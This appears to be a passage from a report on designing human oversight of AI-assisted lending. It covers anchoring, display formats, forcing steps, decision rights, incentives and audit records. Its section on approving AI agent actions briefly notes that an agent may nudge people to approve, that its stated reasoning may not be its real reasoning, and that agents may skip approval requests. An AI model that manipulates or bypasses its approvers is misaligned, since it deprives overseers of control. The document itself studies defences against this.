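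A firm can reduce anchoring by asking for a provisional judgement before revealing the AI's answer. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's answers from the start. The other eight recorded their own diagnoses before seeing the AI's answers and could then revise them.

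| | AI's answer shown at once | Own diagnosis first |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the AI's flagged findings that radiologists also reported | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy on the clearest findings when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy on the clearest findings when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Median time per X-ray | 152 seconds | 139 seconds |

Judging first made the radiologists more independent of the AI. It raised their accuracy by 4 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 2 points when the AI was right, so it raises overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than a third of the time. At the 17% error rate on the lender's referred files, it would lower accuracy by about one point. Nineteen radiologists are too few to confirm differences this small, but the trade-off is believable. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), a review of earlier experiments, also reports that people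 who judge first rely less on wrong advice, but that experts who do so make less use of good advice too.

The extra step did not measurably slow the radiologists down. Its main drawback was that they revised only about 5% of the diagnoses on which the AI disagreed with them. By contrast, experts in the pathology study *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) moved their estimates about halfway to the AI's, and further under time pressure. It may be easier to adjust an estimate than to reverse a yes-or-no decision. If so, the lender should first ask its reviewers for a risk estimate, as the German savings bank study did, and only later for a decision.

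Judging first also lets the lender compare the reviewer's first answer, the AI's answer and the final decision on every file. Testing for complementarity requires all three. If reviewers see the AI's answer at once, the lender has no record of what they would have decided alone.

None of this research compares the two orders among professional loan staff. In the loan experiment in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), all participants decided before seeing the AI's advice, so the experiment can't show whether the order mattered.

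### A recommendation, a probability or an argument

The best evidence from finance about what to display comes from *Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025), in which 150 loan officers, underwriters and processors judged simplified versions of real applications for $0.10 per correct decision. One group had no AI, another saw the AI's risk score as a probability, and three others saw only whether the score was above a threshold (30%, 50% or 70%, depending on the group). In theory, the 50% threshold should work best, because it is where someone relying on the AI alone would switch from declining to approving.

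Specialists who saw the yes-or-no signal at 50% were right 4 percentage points more often than those who saw the probability, and 6 points more often than those without AI. They also decided about 7% faster than the probability group.

People can make better decisions with less information. Suppose the AI gives an applicant a 55% chance of repaying, and anything above 50% justifies approval. A loan officer who sees this figure, slightly distrusts the AI and finds the application a little weak may decline. If the screen shows only "yes", as it would for applicants at 70% or 90%, the officer is more likely to approve.

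Even with the best screen in the experiment, the specialists were less accurate than the AI would have been alone, which should concern supporters of human review. The 4-point gain closed 40% of the gap between the probability group and ideal use of the information, leaving about 6 points. Ideal use essentially meant following the AI, because the specialists had no useful information that the AI lacked.

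The lender can't copy the 50% threshold because the experiment weighted both kinds of error equally. The lender's equivalent is its 8% default cut-off. A plain "decline" also hides how far an applicant is from the cut-off, which matters because the board's proposed hardship rule has a higher limit of 10%. A third signal, "decline unless the hardship rule applies", would give the reviewer the information they need without showing a number. Dreyfuss and Hoong tested only two-part signals, so the lender would have to test this one.

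Displaying the AI's confidence also has risks. In a loan-application task in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), laypeople relied more on the AI and reported less mental effort when it displayed high confidence. Relying more on the AI is reasonable if high confidence means fewer errors. But if the AI showed high confidence on a file like the one with the misread payslip, the display would discourage the reviewer from checking.

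The AI can present evidence for both sides instead of giving an answer. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Debate Improves Corporate Credit Reasoning in Financial AI*, built two systems that write reports with evidence for and against a company's ability to repay. In one, a single language model looks for favourable and unfavourable signs. In the other, two teams of three AI agents debate whether the company can repay, and another agent summarises both cases without naming a winner. Five credit professionals read reports on three South Korean companies and rated the debate reports more useful and better argued. A debate took about 92 seconds, compared with about 1,900 seconds for a person to write a similar report.

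Lee and colleagues did not test whether the reports improved lending decisions. A debate format could even mislead, because two equally long arguments may make a company that will almost certainly default seem about as likely to repay.

### When explanations help and when they only persuade

Many firms add explanations in the hope that reviewers will notice bad reasoning. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, tested this with 240 people who judged whether used cars were overpriced. A language model gave advice that was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw only its overall advice. Others also saw an explanation, separate opinions based on the car's photographs and its specifications, or both. In the lender's terms, the simplest and fullest screens compare like this:

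| | Overall advice only | Separate opinions and explanations added |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| False-overturn rate | 32.2% | 22.6% |
| Correct final decisions | 61.8% | 66.9% |

People made better decisions with the fuller screen because they agreed with the AI more often, and the AI was usually right. They did not get noticeably better at telling good advice from bad. On the signal detection measures, their skill at this (*d*′) rose only from about 0.3 to 0.4, while their leaning towards acceptance (*c*) rose from 0.3 to 0.6. If a firm uses such a screen for a backup check, its overall accuracy may improve while the check catches fewer errors.

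Explanations can help more if they make the AI's work easy to verify. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced misplaced reliance only when checking the AI took less effort than solving the task alone. If the screen shows "Income: $25,000" beside the payslip, a reviewer can check it in seconds, whereas "Income was too low" is hard to check.

The field experiments with loan evaluators in *1 + 1 > 2?* and *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) are more encouraging about explanations. Those evaluators assessed borrowers for a living, while the used-car buyers were members of the public with 16 listings to judge. So the lender has some reason to show explanations to experienced staff who can examine them, but little reason to expect much from adding them to an eight-minute review.

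The lender should display facts separately from the AI's assessments. *CredWise* (2026), a design for a credit-review system, gives the reviewer the prediction, the relevant policy, the explanation and the financial analysis as separate pieces of evidence. A reviewer can then see that the 8% figure comes from the policy text and the 9% figure is only an estimate. If a language model blends this evidence into one fluent paragraph, an invented policy may look just like a real one.

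### Steps that force the reviewer to think

Designers can also add steps, called cognitive forcing functions, that make it harder to accept an answer without thinking. Examples include a delay before the AI's answer appears, a button the reviewer must press to see it, and a required written reason. In the best-known early test, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that such steps reduced reliance on wrong AI advice more than ordinary explanations did. But Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) note in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* that people often found the most effective steps frustrating or cumbersome.

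Newer results are less favourable. Ghosh and colleagues gave 214 people AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, and planted an error in three of the plans. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, a second had to consider what would happen if an important step failed or changed, and a third had to do both. A fourth group only had to click "Proceed".

The group that looked for assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and the "what if" group accepted it most often. The difference between these two groups was statistically clear, but neither differed clearly from the people who just clicked. After the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the people who looked for assumptions were less likely than those who just clicked to judge the work correctly. Ghosh and colleagues recommend the assumptions prompt, but their results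 don't show that it beats having no prompt. Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful, so a firm can't rely on its staff's opinions to choose between prompts.

*AI Watchdog* also cites a study of 373 people making decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing steps failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. The steps failed particularly with people who don't much enjoy hard thinking, and these may be the people a firm most wants to influence.

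If writing a reason took two minutes on each of the 1,500 referred files, it would take the lender's reviewers 50 hours a month and cost $3,000. Preventing just two extra errors a month would cover that cost. The lender should ask for a reason whether the reviewer accepts or overrides the AI's recommendation. If only overrides need one, reviewers can avoid the extra work by accepting. The question should also be specific, such as which document supports the income figure, because reviewers could answer a general question with "agree with the AI". The lender could find out whether the question is worth keeping by planting errors in test files and comparing how many reviewers catch with and without it.

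### When the person and the AI disagree

In the used-car experiment, the opinion based on photographs sometimes agreed with the one based on specifications and sometimes conflicted with it. The researchers chose the cars so that the overall advice was right 75% of the time in both cases. When the two opinions agreed, people who could see them followed the advice more often, as if agreement made it more likely to be right. Seeing the opinions conflict did not change what people did.

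Mishra and colleagues suggest three changes: show the separate opinions only when they conflict, state what a conflict means for the AI's reliability, and explain the conflict itself instead of giving each side's case. The lender's screen might read, "Bank statements suggest steady income, but the credit file shows missed payments. On files like this, the AI is wrong 20% of the time." The lender would have to calculate that 20% from audited files. Nobody has yet tested these changes.

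A person who disagrees with the AI needs a way to settle the disagreement. In the partnership example, the AI was right in 73% of disagreements across all applications, but that may not hold for the referred files. If the person's and the AI's mistakes are unrelated, whoever makes fewer mistakes on a group of files will be right in most disagreements about them. The AI is wrong on 17% of referred files, so an underwriter who is wrong on 10% of them would be right in about 65% of disagreements, while one who is wrong on 25% would be right in about 38%. The lender can measure both error rates and use them to decide whose answer stands if nothing else settles the disagreement.

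When the reviewer and the AI disagree, seeking new evidence is better than defaulting to either answer. The screen can show which fact the two answers depend on and suggest how to check it, for example by asking for a second payslip. If the disagreement remains, a second underwriter can judge the file without seeing either answer. Leaving the reviewer to ask for that help would be a mistake, because the radiologists who had judged first were less likely than the others to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

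Wang and colleagues found that differences between how evaluators and the algorithm made decisions led to more disagreement but did not improve the joint decisions. A lender should therefore not set a target for the number of disagreements.

### Few warnings, and one that is hard to dismiss

A warning can have a strong effect even when it adds almost no information. The radiologists' AI displayed a red triangle when its confidence in a finding reached 60%. Among radiologists who saw the AI's answers from the start, 48% identified findings just above this threshold and 20% identified findings just below it. Among those who made their own judgement first, the figures were 40% and 25%. The AI was almost equally confident in both groups of findings, so the triangle probably caused much of the difference. Its absence may also have reassured radiologists who should have kept looking.

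Extra warnings quickly lose their value. If the lender adds five independent warnings, and each appears on 10% of files where the AI is right, 41% of those files will show at least one false alarm. Reviewers would soon learn to click past them, much as Citigroup's traders did.

A warning is also more likely to be right on files that are already doubtful. A warning that appears on 80% of the AI's errors and 10% of its correct recommendations would appear 1,280 times across all 10,000 applications and be right 25% of the time. On the 1,500 referred files, it would appear about 330 times and be right 62% of the time.

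The lender could rank its warnings by the probability of an error multiplied by its cost, and show only the highest. To dismiss a serious warning, the reviewer should have to enter the missing fact. For example, if the income on the form doesn't match the bank deposits, the reviewer would type in the figure from the payslip, which is much harder to do by habit than clicking "OK". Less urgent signals can appear as marks on the page. Loan officers already treat striking figures as red flags, so a mark beside three missed payments in a row may be enough to prompt a phone call. However, *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* did not test warning designs.

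### Approving what an AI agent does

With an AI agent, the reviewer has to approve a series of actions. Suppose the lender uses an agent to complete approved loans. The agent collects missing documents, draws up the contract, sends it to the borrower and pays the money to the borrower's card companies. If this takes 12 actions per loan and the lender approves 300 loans a day, the eight reviewers would each get 450 requests a day, or nearly one a minute, if every action needed approval.

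Approving the agent's plan once is much quicker, but Ghosh and colleagues found that people miss errors in plans too. The agent may also depart from a good plan, which their experiment did not test because they made every draft consistent with its plan.

Approval is better placed just before a step that the lender can't easily undo. The lender can correct a contract before anyone signs it, but getting $15,000 back from a card company is difficult. Approving every payment would mean about 38 approvals a day for each reviewer. Software could release payments that match the signed contract and go to a verified account, so that people review only the exceptions. Each approval should cover one exact amount and account, and lapse if the agent changes either.

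*On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examined 22 publicly available agent systems and identified six common design patterns. The table applies these patterns to the lender's agent.

| Pattern | At the lender | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Visible reasoning, plans and actions | The reviewer can follow each step towards payment | The stated reasoning may not be the agent's real reasoning, and too much detail overwhelms people |
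| Pause and takeover | The reviewer can stop the agent and finish the loan by hand | Some actions may already be under way |
| Watch mode | A person must watch while the agent uses the banking site | Someone who is present may not be paying attention |
| Custom rules | "Ask before any payment to a new account" | Vague rules fail, and an agent may nudge people to approve |
| Editable memory | Staff can delete a wrong belief about a borrower | People may not find the setting |
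| Visible sandbox (a closed-off area where the agent works) | The screen shows that test payments can't reach real accounts | Few systems show whether the sandbox is still secure |

These patterns come from general-purpose software, and Feng and colleagues did not measure whether they prevent errors. If a reviewer presses the pause button during a payment, the agent might stop at once, finish the payment, or leave the borrower with two of three cards paid off. The lender has to decide in advance what the button does and tell staff. An "undo" button should appear only beside steps that the lender can reverse.

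The agent should not control the screen on which people approve its actions. Cheng and Cheng propose a separate approval service that all of a firm's agents would use. An agent sends it the proposed action with the relevant facts, then waits. The service decides whether a person is needed, who that should be, what kind of response to ask for and how to reach them. The firm can then change a limit in one place, and an agent can't skip the request just because someone forgot to program it. For payments, the service should also take the amount and account number directly from the payment system, since an agent that has misread the account number will repeat the mistake in its summary.

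Cheng and Cheng also suggest that if people repeatedly approve similar actions, the firm may be able to automate them. Automating them is risky unless the firm first plants errors to test whether reviewers catch them, because reviewers who have stopped reading also approve everything.

For software development, *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (Macedo, 2026) recommends that an agent never approve its own work and that every task end in a named state, such as "success", "blocked" or "stalled", so that a failure can't be mistaken for a success. If a lender's agent can't verify a card account, the reviewer should see "blocked: account not verified", not a payment request with one field left blank.

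### Two screens for the same loan

Both screens below are for the hospital applicant, whose estimated risk is 9%. Suppose the lender has adopted the hardship rule and asks about illness on its form, but this applicant left the question blank. The times are assumptions that the lender would need to check against its own records.

The backup checker sees the recommendation first and has 20 minutes to look for a mistake:

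| Field | What it shows | Minutes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | "Decline unless the hardship rule applies" | 1 | Finance, for a two-part signal; the third option is untested |
| Data beside documents | Income next to the payslip, debts next to the credit file | 10 | Borrowed: explanations help when checking is easy |
| Main reason | "Three missed payments two years ago" | 3 | Finance: reasons helped loan evaluators in field experiments |
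| Top warning | "Illness question not answered" | 2 | Untested in finance; the effect of flags comes from radiology |
| Decision and reason | Accept, correct the data and rerun the model, or pass to a partner | 4 | Borrowed, with mixed results |

The active partner has 45 minutes and doesn't see the AI's view until the fifth field:

| Field | What it shows | Minutes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
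| Application and documents | The full file, without a score | 15 | Finance: rich information helped evaluators who also had explanations |
| Payment timeline | Three missed payments in a row, and none since | 3 | Finance: officers use striking figures to direct their questions |
| Phone call and notes | "In hospital for three months. Will send letter." | 15 | Finance: Chen and colleagues link such information to higher profit |
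| Own estimate | "About 7%", locked before the next field opens | 3 | Borrowed from radiology; also used in the savings bank study, which did not compare orders |
| AI's view | The same three-part signal, with evidence for and against | 4 | Partly finance: credit professionals liked two-sided reports, but nobody tested their decisions |
| Point of difference | "The AI counts the missed payments in full" | 3 | Proposed after the used-car study, but untested |
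| Decision and ground | Wrong estimate, hardship rule, or send to committee | 2 | Untested |

The backup checker will probably find that every figure matches its document. The recommendation is correct under the ordinary cut-off, so the checker may accept it unless the blank answer prompts them to pass the file on. This screen helps reviewers catch misread incomes and duplicated debts, but they can easily miss facts that aren't in the file, or trust a bad risk estimate because the data behind it are right.

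The partner learns about the hospital stay and can approve the loan once the letter arrives. But the partner may believe a persuasive story, favour applicants who are easy to talk to, or hold on to a first impression after the AI has pointed out a real problem. The letter protects against the first risk. To detect the other two, the lender would have to compare partners' decisions across many files.

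At $60 an hour, a partner's review costs $45, which is $25 more than a backup check. If each error costs $2,000, a partner's review must prevent at least one more error per 80 files than a backup check to cover the difference, after subtracting any errors it adds. The lender can't give all 1,500 files a partner's review, because that would take 1,125 hours a month and its eight reviewers have 960. It could give the 500 files with the highest chance of error to partners and the other 1,000 to backup checkers, which would take about 708 hours. After another 100 hours for the random sample of unreferred files, partners would have time to review about 200 files passed to them by checkers, including the hospital applicant's.

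## Giving the human authority to change the outcome

At the invented lender, a partner who has phoned the hospital applicant and read the letter has good reason to approve the loan. But the applicant gets the money only if no one reverses the approval. If the head of credit reverses most such approvals, or each one reduces the partner's bonus, the partner will soon go back to accepting the AI's recommendations.

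### How a decision-maker can end up deciding very little

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, explained why the right to decide and control over the decision can come apart. In their model, a superior can always overrule a subordinate. The superior learns enough to make an independent choice with probability *E*, and the subordinate does so with probability *e*. An informed superior picks the best project, worth *B*. An uninformed one accepts the subordinate's proposal for fear of picking something worse, and gains α*B* on average, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well the proposal serves the superior's interests. Before subtracting the cost of learning, the superior expects to gain:

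*E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × α*B*

The second term covers the cases in which the subordinate has real authority.

When the lender's reviewers checked every application, they were the superiors in this model and the AI was the subordinate. They had time to read 24 of their 62 daily files, so *E* was at most 39%. The AI made a recommendation on every file, so *e* was 1. Its recommendations therefore decided at least 61% of cases, although a reviewer signed all of them. Laziness isn't needed to explain this, because the AI was right 96% of the time and overriding it without reading the file would nearly always have made the decision worse.

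Because software has no career interests, α here measures instead how closely the objective that managers gave the model matches what the reviewer is supposed to protect. If the system maximises profit, α is low for the customer it steers towards the seven-year loan. "The model decides" is shorthand, because the real authority lies with whoever chose its objective, data and cut-off.

Giving reviewers fewer files raises *E*, but reviewers can still lose control if the system determines which options they see. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority to AI. It warns that a system can acquire real authority by proposing the options and framing the trade-offs, even if managers keep the final sign-off. A reviewer whose screen offers only "approve for seven years" and "decline" may never consider the four-year loan.

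Aghion and Tirole also found that subordinates who expect to be overruled have less reason to gather information. At the lender, the partner is subordinate to the head of credit. A partner whose approvals are usually reversed won't spend 15 minutes on the phone with an applicant. The head of credit can encourage those calls by giving up the power to reverse approvals for loans below a certain size, but the lender will then make some loans that the head of credit would have declined.

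### Three failures in public services

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) adopts four practical conditions for this kind of authority from research by Sterz and colleagues. The person needs a way to intervene, enough information to judge the system's decisions, the freedom to overrule them, and intentions that fit the role.

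Three of its examples show what happens when a condition is missing. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers could formally override it, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. In 2020, England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm that gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Its external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were supposed to check automated debt notices to welfare recipients, but their targets rewarded volume over accuracy.

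These cases are useful even though none of the systems belonged to a bank or resembled a modern language model. The obstacles came from managers, targets and a lack of authority, and a bank can face the same ones.

In May 2026 the EDPS turned its paper into a self-assessment list. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) covers topics including job descriptions, workloads, escalation, appeals and records.

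### Decision rights in writing

The lender can start by writing down who may do what:

| Right | Who holds it | Limit | Sign that it exists only on paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve against the AI's advice | Partner | Loans up to $25,000, within the board's risk limits | The head of credit reverses many approvals |
| Veto an approval | Partner | Needs a specific reason that the lender can give the applicant | Vetoes stop after managers complain about lost sales |
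| Pause automatic decisions | Any reviewer | Two hours, after which the head of credit decides | Nobody knows how to do it, or it fails in a drill |
| Escalate | Any reviewer | Disputed facts go to a second underwriter, and questions of fairness to the committee | The same two people send every case |

The right to pause matters most when a problem affects many files at once. The EDPS checklist includes "stop-the-line" authority, which lets staff halt the whole system without risk of reprisal if they suspect a general problem. At the lender, a two-hour pause would delay about 125 applications. If each delay costs $20 in lost business, the pause costs $2,500. If a faulty update made the model decline two-thirds of applicants instead of 40%, it would wrongly decline about 33 of those 125, at a cost of roughly $67,000. A pause is worthwhile if the reviewer's suspicion is right more than about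 4% of the time. Most worthwhile pauses could be false alarms, so a manager who reprimands staff for false alarms will get too few pauses.

Written rights can also fail because of small inconveniences, such as having to justify overrides more fully than acceptances. *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), the law firm DLA Piper's commentary on the checklist, warns that this imbalance can turn a recommendation into the decision in a high-volume office. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), which is about scientific research, adds that approvers must be able to ask for further checks.

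### Challenging the model itself

Reviewers who see one file at a time can't tell whether the model is sound, so somebody else has to test it and be able to delay its release. Banks usually organise such checks into "three lines of defence", which Mila (2026), an AI research institute in Quebec, describes as the developers, an internal audit team and a separate independent audit team. In March 2026, Mila held a discussion with about 30 people from around 15 Canadian financial institutions. Participants said that all three lines often lack AI expertise. Some audit teams involved developers in auditing their own systems.

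A lender can look for this problem by comparing the names on the model's design documents with those on its test reports. It can also check whether the testers' objections have ever delayed a release or moved a threshold. If they haven't, the testers may have as little power as Ofqual's advisers. Finally, the lender can measure how long it takes to fix the problems testers find. Three months before the mistaken basket trade, Citigroup's auditors had reported the unmonitored overrides of soft warnings, so the independent challenge had identified the problem, but the bank did not act on it in time.

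### A named senior manager

The UK's Senior Managers regime makes individuals answerable for whole areas of a firm. Parliament created it after the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators had struggled to hold individual bankers responsible. It has covered banks since 2016 and most other financial firms since 2019. Senior managers need a regulator's approval and have a written statement of their responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can penalise the manager, but it must show that they did not take the steps that someone in their position could reasonably have taken to prevent it. Senior managers may delegate work, provided they choose a suitable person and oversee the result. (The Treasury consulted on a lighter version of the regime in 2025, so firms should check the current rules.)

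The regime predates today's AI systems, so a firm has to work out whose responsibilities cover them. Suppose the invented lender assigns its credit model to the head of credit. Reasonable steps might include approving the referral threshold, reading and acting on the results of the planted-error tests, and checking that someone has tried the pause button. Buying the model from a supplier wouldn't remove the duty. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined the former chief information officer of the bank TSB over a failed move to a new IT platform. The officer had not made sure the bank properly tested its supplier's assurances.

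The arrangement can fail when there are gaps between people's responsibilities. The head of credit may answer for the cut-off and the technology chief for the software, while nobody answers for how the two work together. The lender can check for this by taking last month's worst decision and asking who could have prevented it. If the answer is nobody, or three people, the statements of responsibility need rewriting. The arrangement can also fail when the manager signs without scrutiny, as with the annual certificate that Knight Capital's chief executive signed. Minutes in which the manager never asks a question or changes anything are a warning sign.

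### Targets and pay

A lender can discourage overrides without banning them. Suppose partners approve 50 hardship loans a month against the AI's advice, each with a 9% risk of default. On average, four or five of those borrowers will default even if every approval followed the board's policy. If the head of credit treats each default as the partner's mistake, partners will learn to decline, because nobody will ever know whether a declined applicant would have repaid. The lender should judge an override by the evidence available when it was made. If these approvals drop sharply after one borrower defaults, the lender is probably judging overrides by their results.

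*When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) identifies prevailing incentive structures as one reason people rely too much on AI advice. Reviewers could be paid a bonus for each correct decision, but this gets very expensive as the AI improves. Suppose the effort of checking a file carefully costs a reviewer the equivalent of $5. On the referred files, the AI is wrong 17% of the time and a careful reviewer catches half of those errors, so careful checking raises the chance of a correct decision by 8.5 percentage points. Ignoring false overturns, the bonus must be at least $5 ÷ 0.085, or about $59 per correct decision, to make the effort worthwhile. If the AI's error rate on these files fell to 4%, the bonus would have to be $250, and nearly all of that money would reward decisions that would have been right anyway.

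Bastani and Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, they conclude that a rational firm may delay adopting better AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* proposes audits that use a small fraction of specially designed tasks to give workers a reason to check. The lender could use its planted errors for this. If one file in 20 contains a planted error, a bonus of $200 for each one caught makes careful checking worthwhile and costs about $5 per file, however rarely the AI itself makes mistakes. The lender would also have to deduct something for false overturns, or reviewers could collect the bonus by overriding everything. The scheme works only while reviewers can't recognise the planted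 files.

### Hard cases and appeals

The lender's committee decides ethical cases that the board's policy doesn't cover, but it depends on reviewers to send them. An empty agenda might mean that the policy covers everything, or that reviewers expect trouble if they raise a case. To find out, the lender could check a sample of declined files for illness, bereavement or caring duties, and count how many should have gone to the committee. If applicants often withdraw while waiting, the committee is deciding too slowly to help them.

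An appeal covers the cases that everyone inside the firm missed. It should go to someone who did not make the first decision and reads the file before seeing the first reviewer's reasons. That person also needs the original documents, because if both reviewers look at the same misread income figure, the second will probably agree with the first, as the approvers did in Citigroup's Revlon payment. Handling 200 appeals would take 67 hours a month, which would have to come out of the time planned for partners.

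A very high or very low success rate for appeals is worth investigating. DLA Piper says that repeated successful appeals should lead a firm to fix the cause as well as the individual decisions. A very low rate can be worse. If the lender's random audits show that 3% of its declines are wrong, more than 3% of appeals should succeed, because applicants know their own circumstances and those with a mistake in their file have more reason to appeal. Out of 2,400 appeals a year, that would be more than 72. If only 20 succeed, the second reviewers are probably repeating the first decision.

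### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system fails, the person closest to it often gets the blame. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation "at the expense of the nearest human operator", as Elish puts it in a passage quoted by the EDPS. A firm may even find it convenient to have a powerless reviewer to blame.

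A natural remedy is to match liability to control. Suppose the software misreads the applicant's income of $52,000 as $25,000, a backup checker signs the file, and the lender declines the application. If the checker's screen showed only the wrong figure, the checker could not have found the mistake, and whoever designed the screen and released the software without testing it properly is at fault. If the payslip was next to the figure and the checker had 20 minutes to review the file, the checker shares the fault. The remedy gives sensible answers in both cases.

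Matching liability to control works less well when many people share control. Participants in Mila's discussion raised the "problem of many hands", in which so many teams contribute that nobody is clearly accountable. If ten people each controlled a tenth of a bad decision, holding each liable for a tenth may deter none of them. Mila also notes that financial institutions remain fully accountable for the risks of suppliers' generative AI, although many suppliers won't share enough detail about how it works. Strictly matching liability to control would excuse the bank, and the customer might have no one to claim against.

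People could also avoid liability by avoiding control. A manager might leave the test results unread, or give reviewers a nominal veto so that they take the blame. The "reasonable steps" standard in the Senior Managers regime handles this better because it covers control that a manager should have exercised. The lender could combine the two principles. It would compensate the customer whoever was at fault, the senior manager would answer for the whole process, and reviewers would face discipline only for things they could have known about and changed.

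The EDPS adds that failures should lead to an analysis of root causes. If someone misses a critical alert, investigators should ask why there were so many alerts before asking why that person missed one. The second question still matters because some reviewers are careless, but the lender can't answer it fairly without knowing what was on the screen and how many files the reviewer had that day.

### Strain and lost skill

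Real authority also makes the job more tiring. Hallsworth's *Who wants to be the human in the loop?* describes a Boston Consulting Group study of 1,488 workers who used AI. Those who had to do a lot of oversight reported 12% more mental fatigue, and some described a "fog" that made it hard to think. People who could confidently hand repetitive tasks to AI felt better. The study doesn't prove that oversight caused the fatigue, but it suggests that checking AI can be harder work than it looks.

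Hallsworth worries just as much about the opposite problem, that people who approve almost everything get bored and stop paying attention. The lender's changes could replace one problem with the other, because its reviewers used to skim 62 mostly routine files a day and now receive only doubtful ones. The EDPS checklist includes a maximum workload per shift, rotation between tasks, and "cool-down" periods after demanding decisions. The lender could also spread its random sample of ordinary files through the month so that reviewers don't read hard cases all day.

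That sample also gives junior underwriters some of the practice they lose when the AI decides the easy loans. Sisodia uses the term "AI apprenticeship paradox" for this conflict between helping beginners and letting them learn. In an experiment Sisodia cites, high-school students with unrestricted access to a chatbot did better in maths practice but could do worse later without it. A version designed as a tutor avoided much of the harm. School maths is very different from credit assessment, but the worry about skipping practice applies to both.

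Sisodia proposes a five-stage training method, which nobody has yet shown to work better than the alternatives. At the lender, a junior would:

1. assess a loan without AI
2. do a similar one with it
3. search an AI-written assessment for planted errors
4. defend the reasoning aloud to a senior underwriter
5. assess an unfamiliar kind of borrower some weeks later, again without AI

Experienced staff need practice as well. The EDPS recommends periodically testing how people decide without the system. It describes a similar practice in airport security, where software inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images of luggage and immediately tells screeners whether they spotted them. The lender could plant errors for its reviewers to find and give them the same quick feedback. If the reviewers' error rate without the AI rises from one year to the next, they are losing the skill that justifies giving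 them authority over it.

### Reconstructing a shared decision

Suppose the hospital applicant's loan defaults, and a year later somebody asks why the lender approved it. The record should contain:

- the application data as they stood that day, and the documents behind them
- the version of the model, its 9% estimate, and the cut-off and hardship rule then in force
- what the partner saw, in what order, and the 7% estimate that the partner entered first
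- the notes of the phone call and the ground for the decision
- any later approval, reversal or appeal

The lender has to save the partner's estimate and reasons as they are made, because it can't reproduce them later, though it might be able to rerun the model. The hospital letter is health data, and most readers need only a note that an authorised colleague has checked it.

Rerunning the model on a past decision requires the version used at the time. In Han's credit experiment, the original and refreshed models ranked applicants by risk almost equally well, but they led to different actions for 23 of 1,937 applicants, all close to a threshold. Keeping the original also let Han test whether changing the stated reasons for a denial would have changed the result.

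Han calls the shortfall between the evidence needed to justify a decision and the evidence the firm has kept the "verifiability gap". In simplified form:

gap = verification required − verification available, or zero if that is negative

The gap between the evidence needed and the evidence available tends to widen when AI agents act, because their greater authority requires more evidence and each handover between agents can lose some of it. If one agent summarises an applicant's file and leaves out an irregular source of income, the next may give an explanation that sounds reasonable but rests on incomplete facts. Suppliers can also withdraw or change the model. Han gave 32 invented financial cases to four successive releases of a commercial model. For each of the last two releases, the most common decision differed from the first release's in about 9% of the cases.

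A firm can close the gap by saving every handover, keeping its own runnable copy of the model, or giving the agent less authority. Consistency alone isn't enough, since one small model in Han's tests gave identical answers on every run but approved all 32 real applications in the sample, including 12 that the original credit model had denied.

The lender can test its records by picking ten old decisions at random and asking someone who wasn't involved to reconstruct them. If that person has to ask the partner what happened, the record is incomplete.

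### What firms say and what they can show

The EDPS checklist is a reasonable test of all these arrangements, but it is easy to pass on paper. It was written for EU institutions to assess themselves, and the EDPS says it is not a formal compliance tool. A bank that uses it should ask for evidence behind each tick:

| Item on the checklist | What the lender can say | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
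| The job description includes overriding | "Partners may approve up to $25,000" | The share of last quarter's overrides that took effect |
| Staff can stop the system without reprisal | A written promise | A timed drill, and how managers treated the last person who raised a false alarm |
| Each person has a maximum workload | "No more than 24 files a day" | Files per person in the busiest week |
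| A tie-breaker settles disagreements | A flow chart | Ten past disagreements, with who prevailed and why |
| Staff sometimes decide without the system | A training plan | Unaided error rates for this year and last |
| The firm analyses every override | A monthly report | A change to the model or policy that followed from one |

*Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), suggests looking at a person's authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence. The table covers the first three fairly well. Assessing diligence requires the planted-error tests, and independence depends largely on who sets the person's pay.

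One part of the EDPS checklist suits a backup checker better than an active partner. The EDPS says that a system which needs frequent human intervention to work correctly is deficient and should not go into use until the firm has fixed it. A backup checker intervenes to correct faults, but an active partner may change many outcomes because of facts learned on the phone, which the model never had. A lender should therefore record whether each override corrected an error, added information or applied the hardship rule, because a productive partnership and a broken model could have the same override rate.

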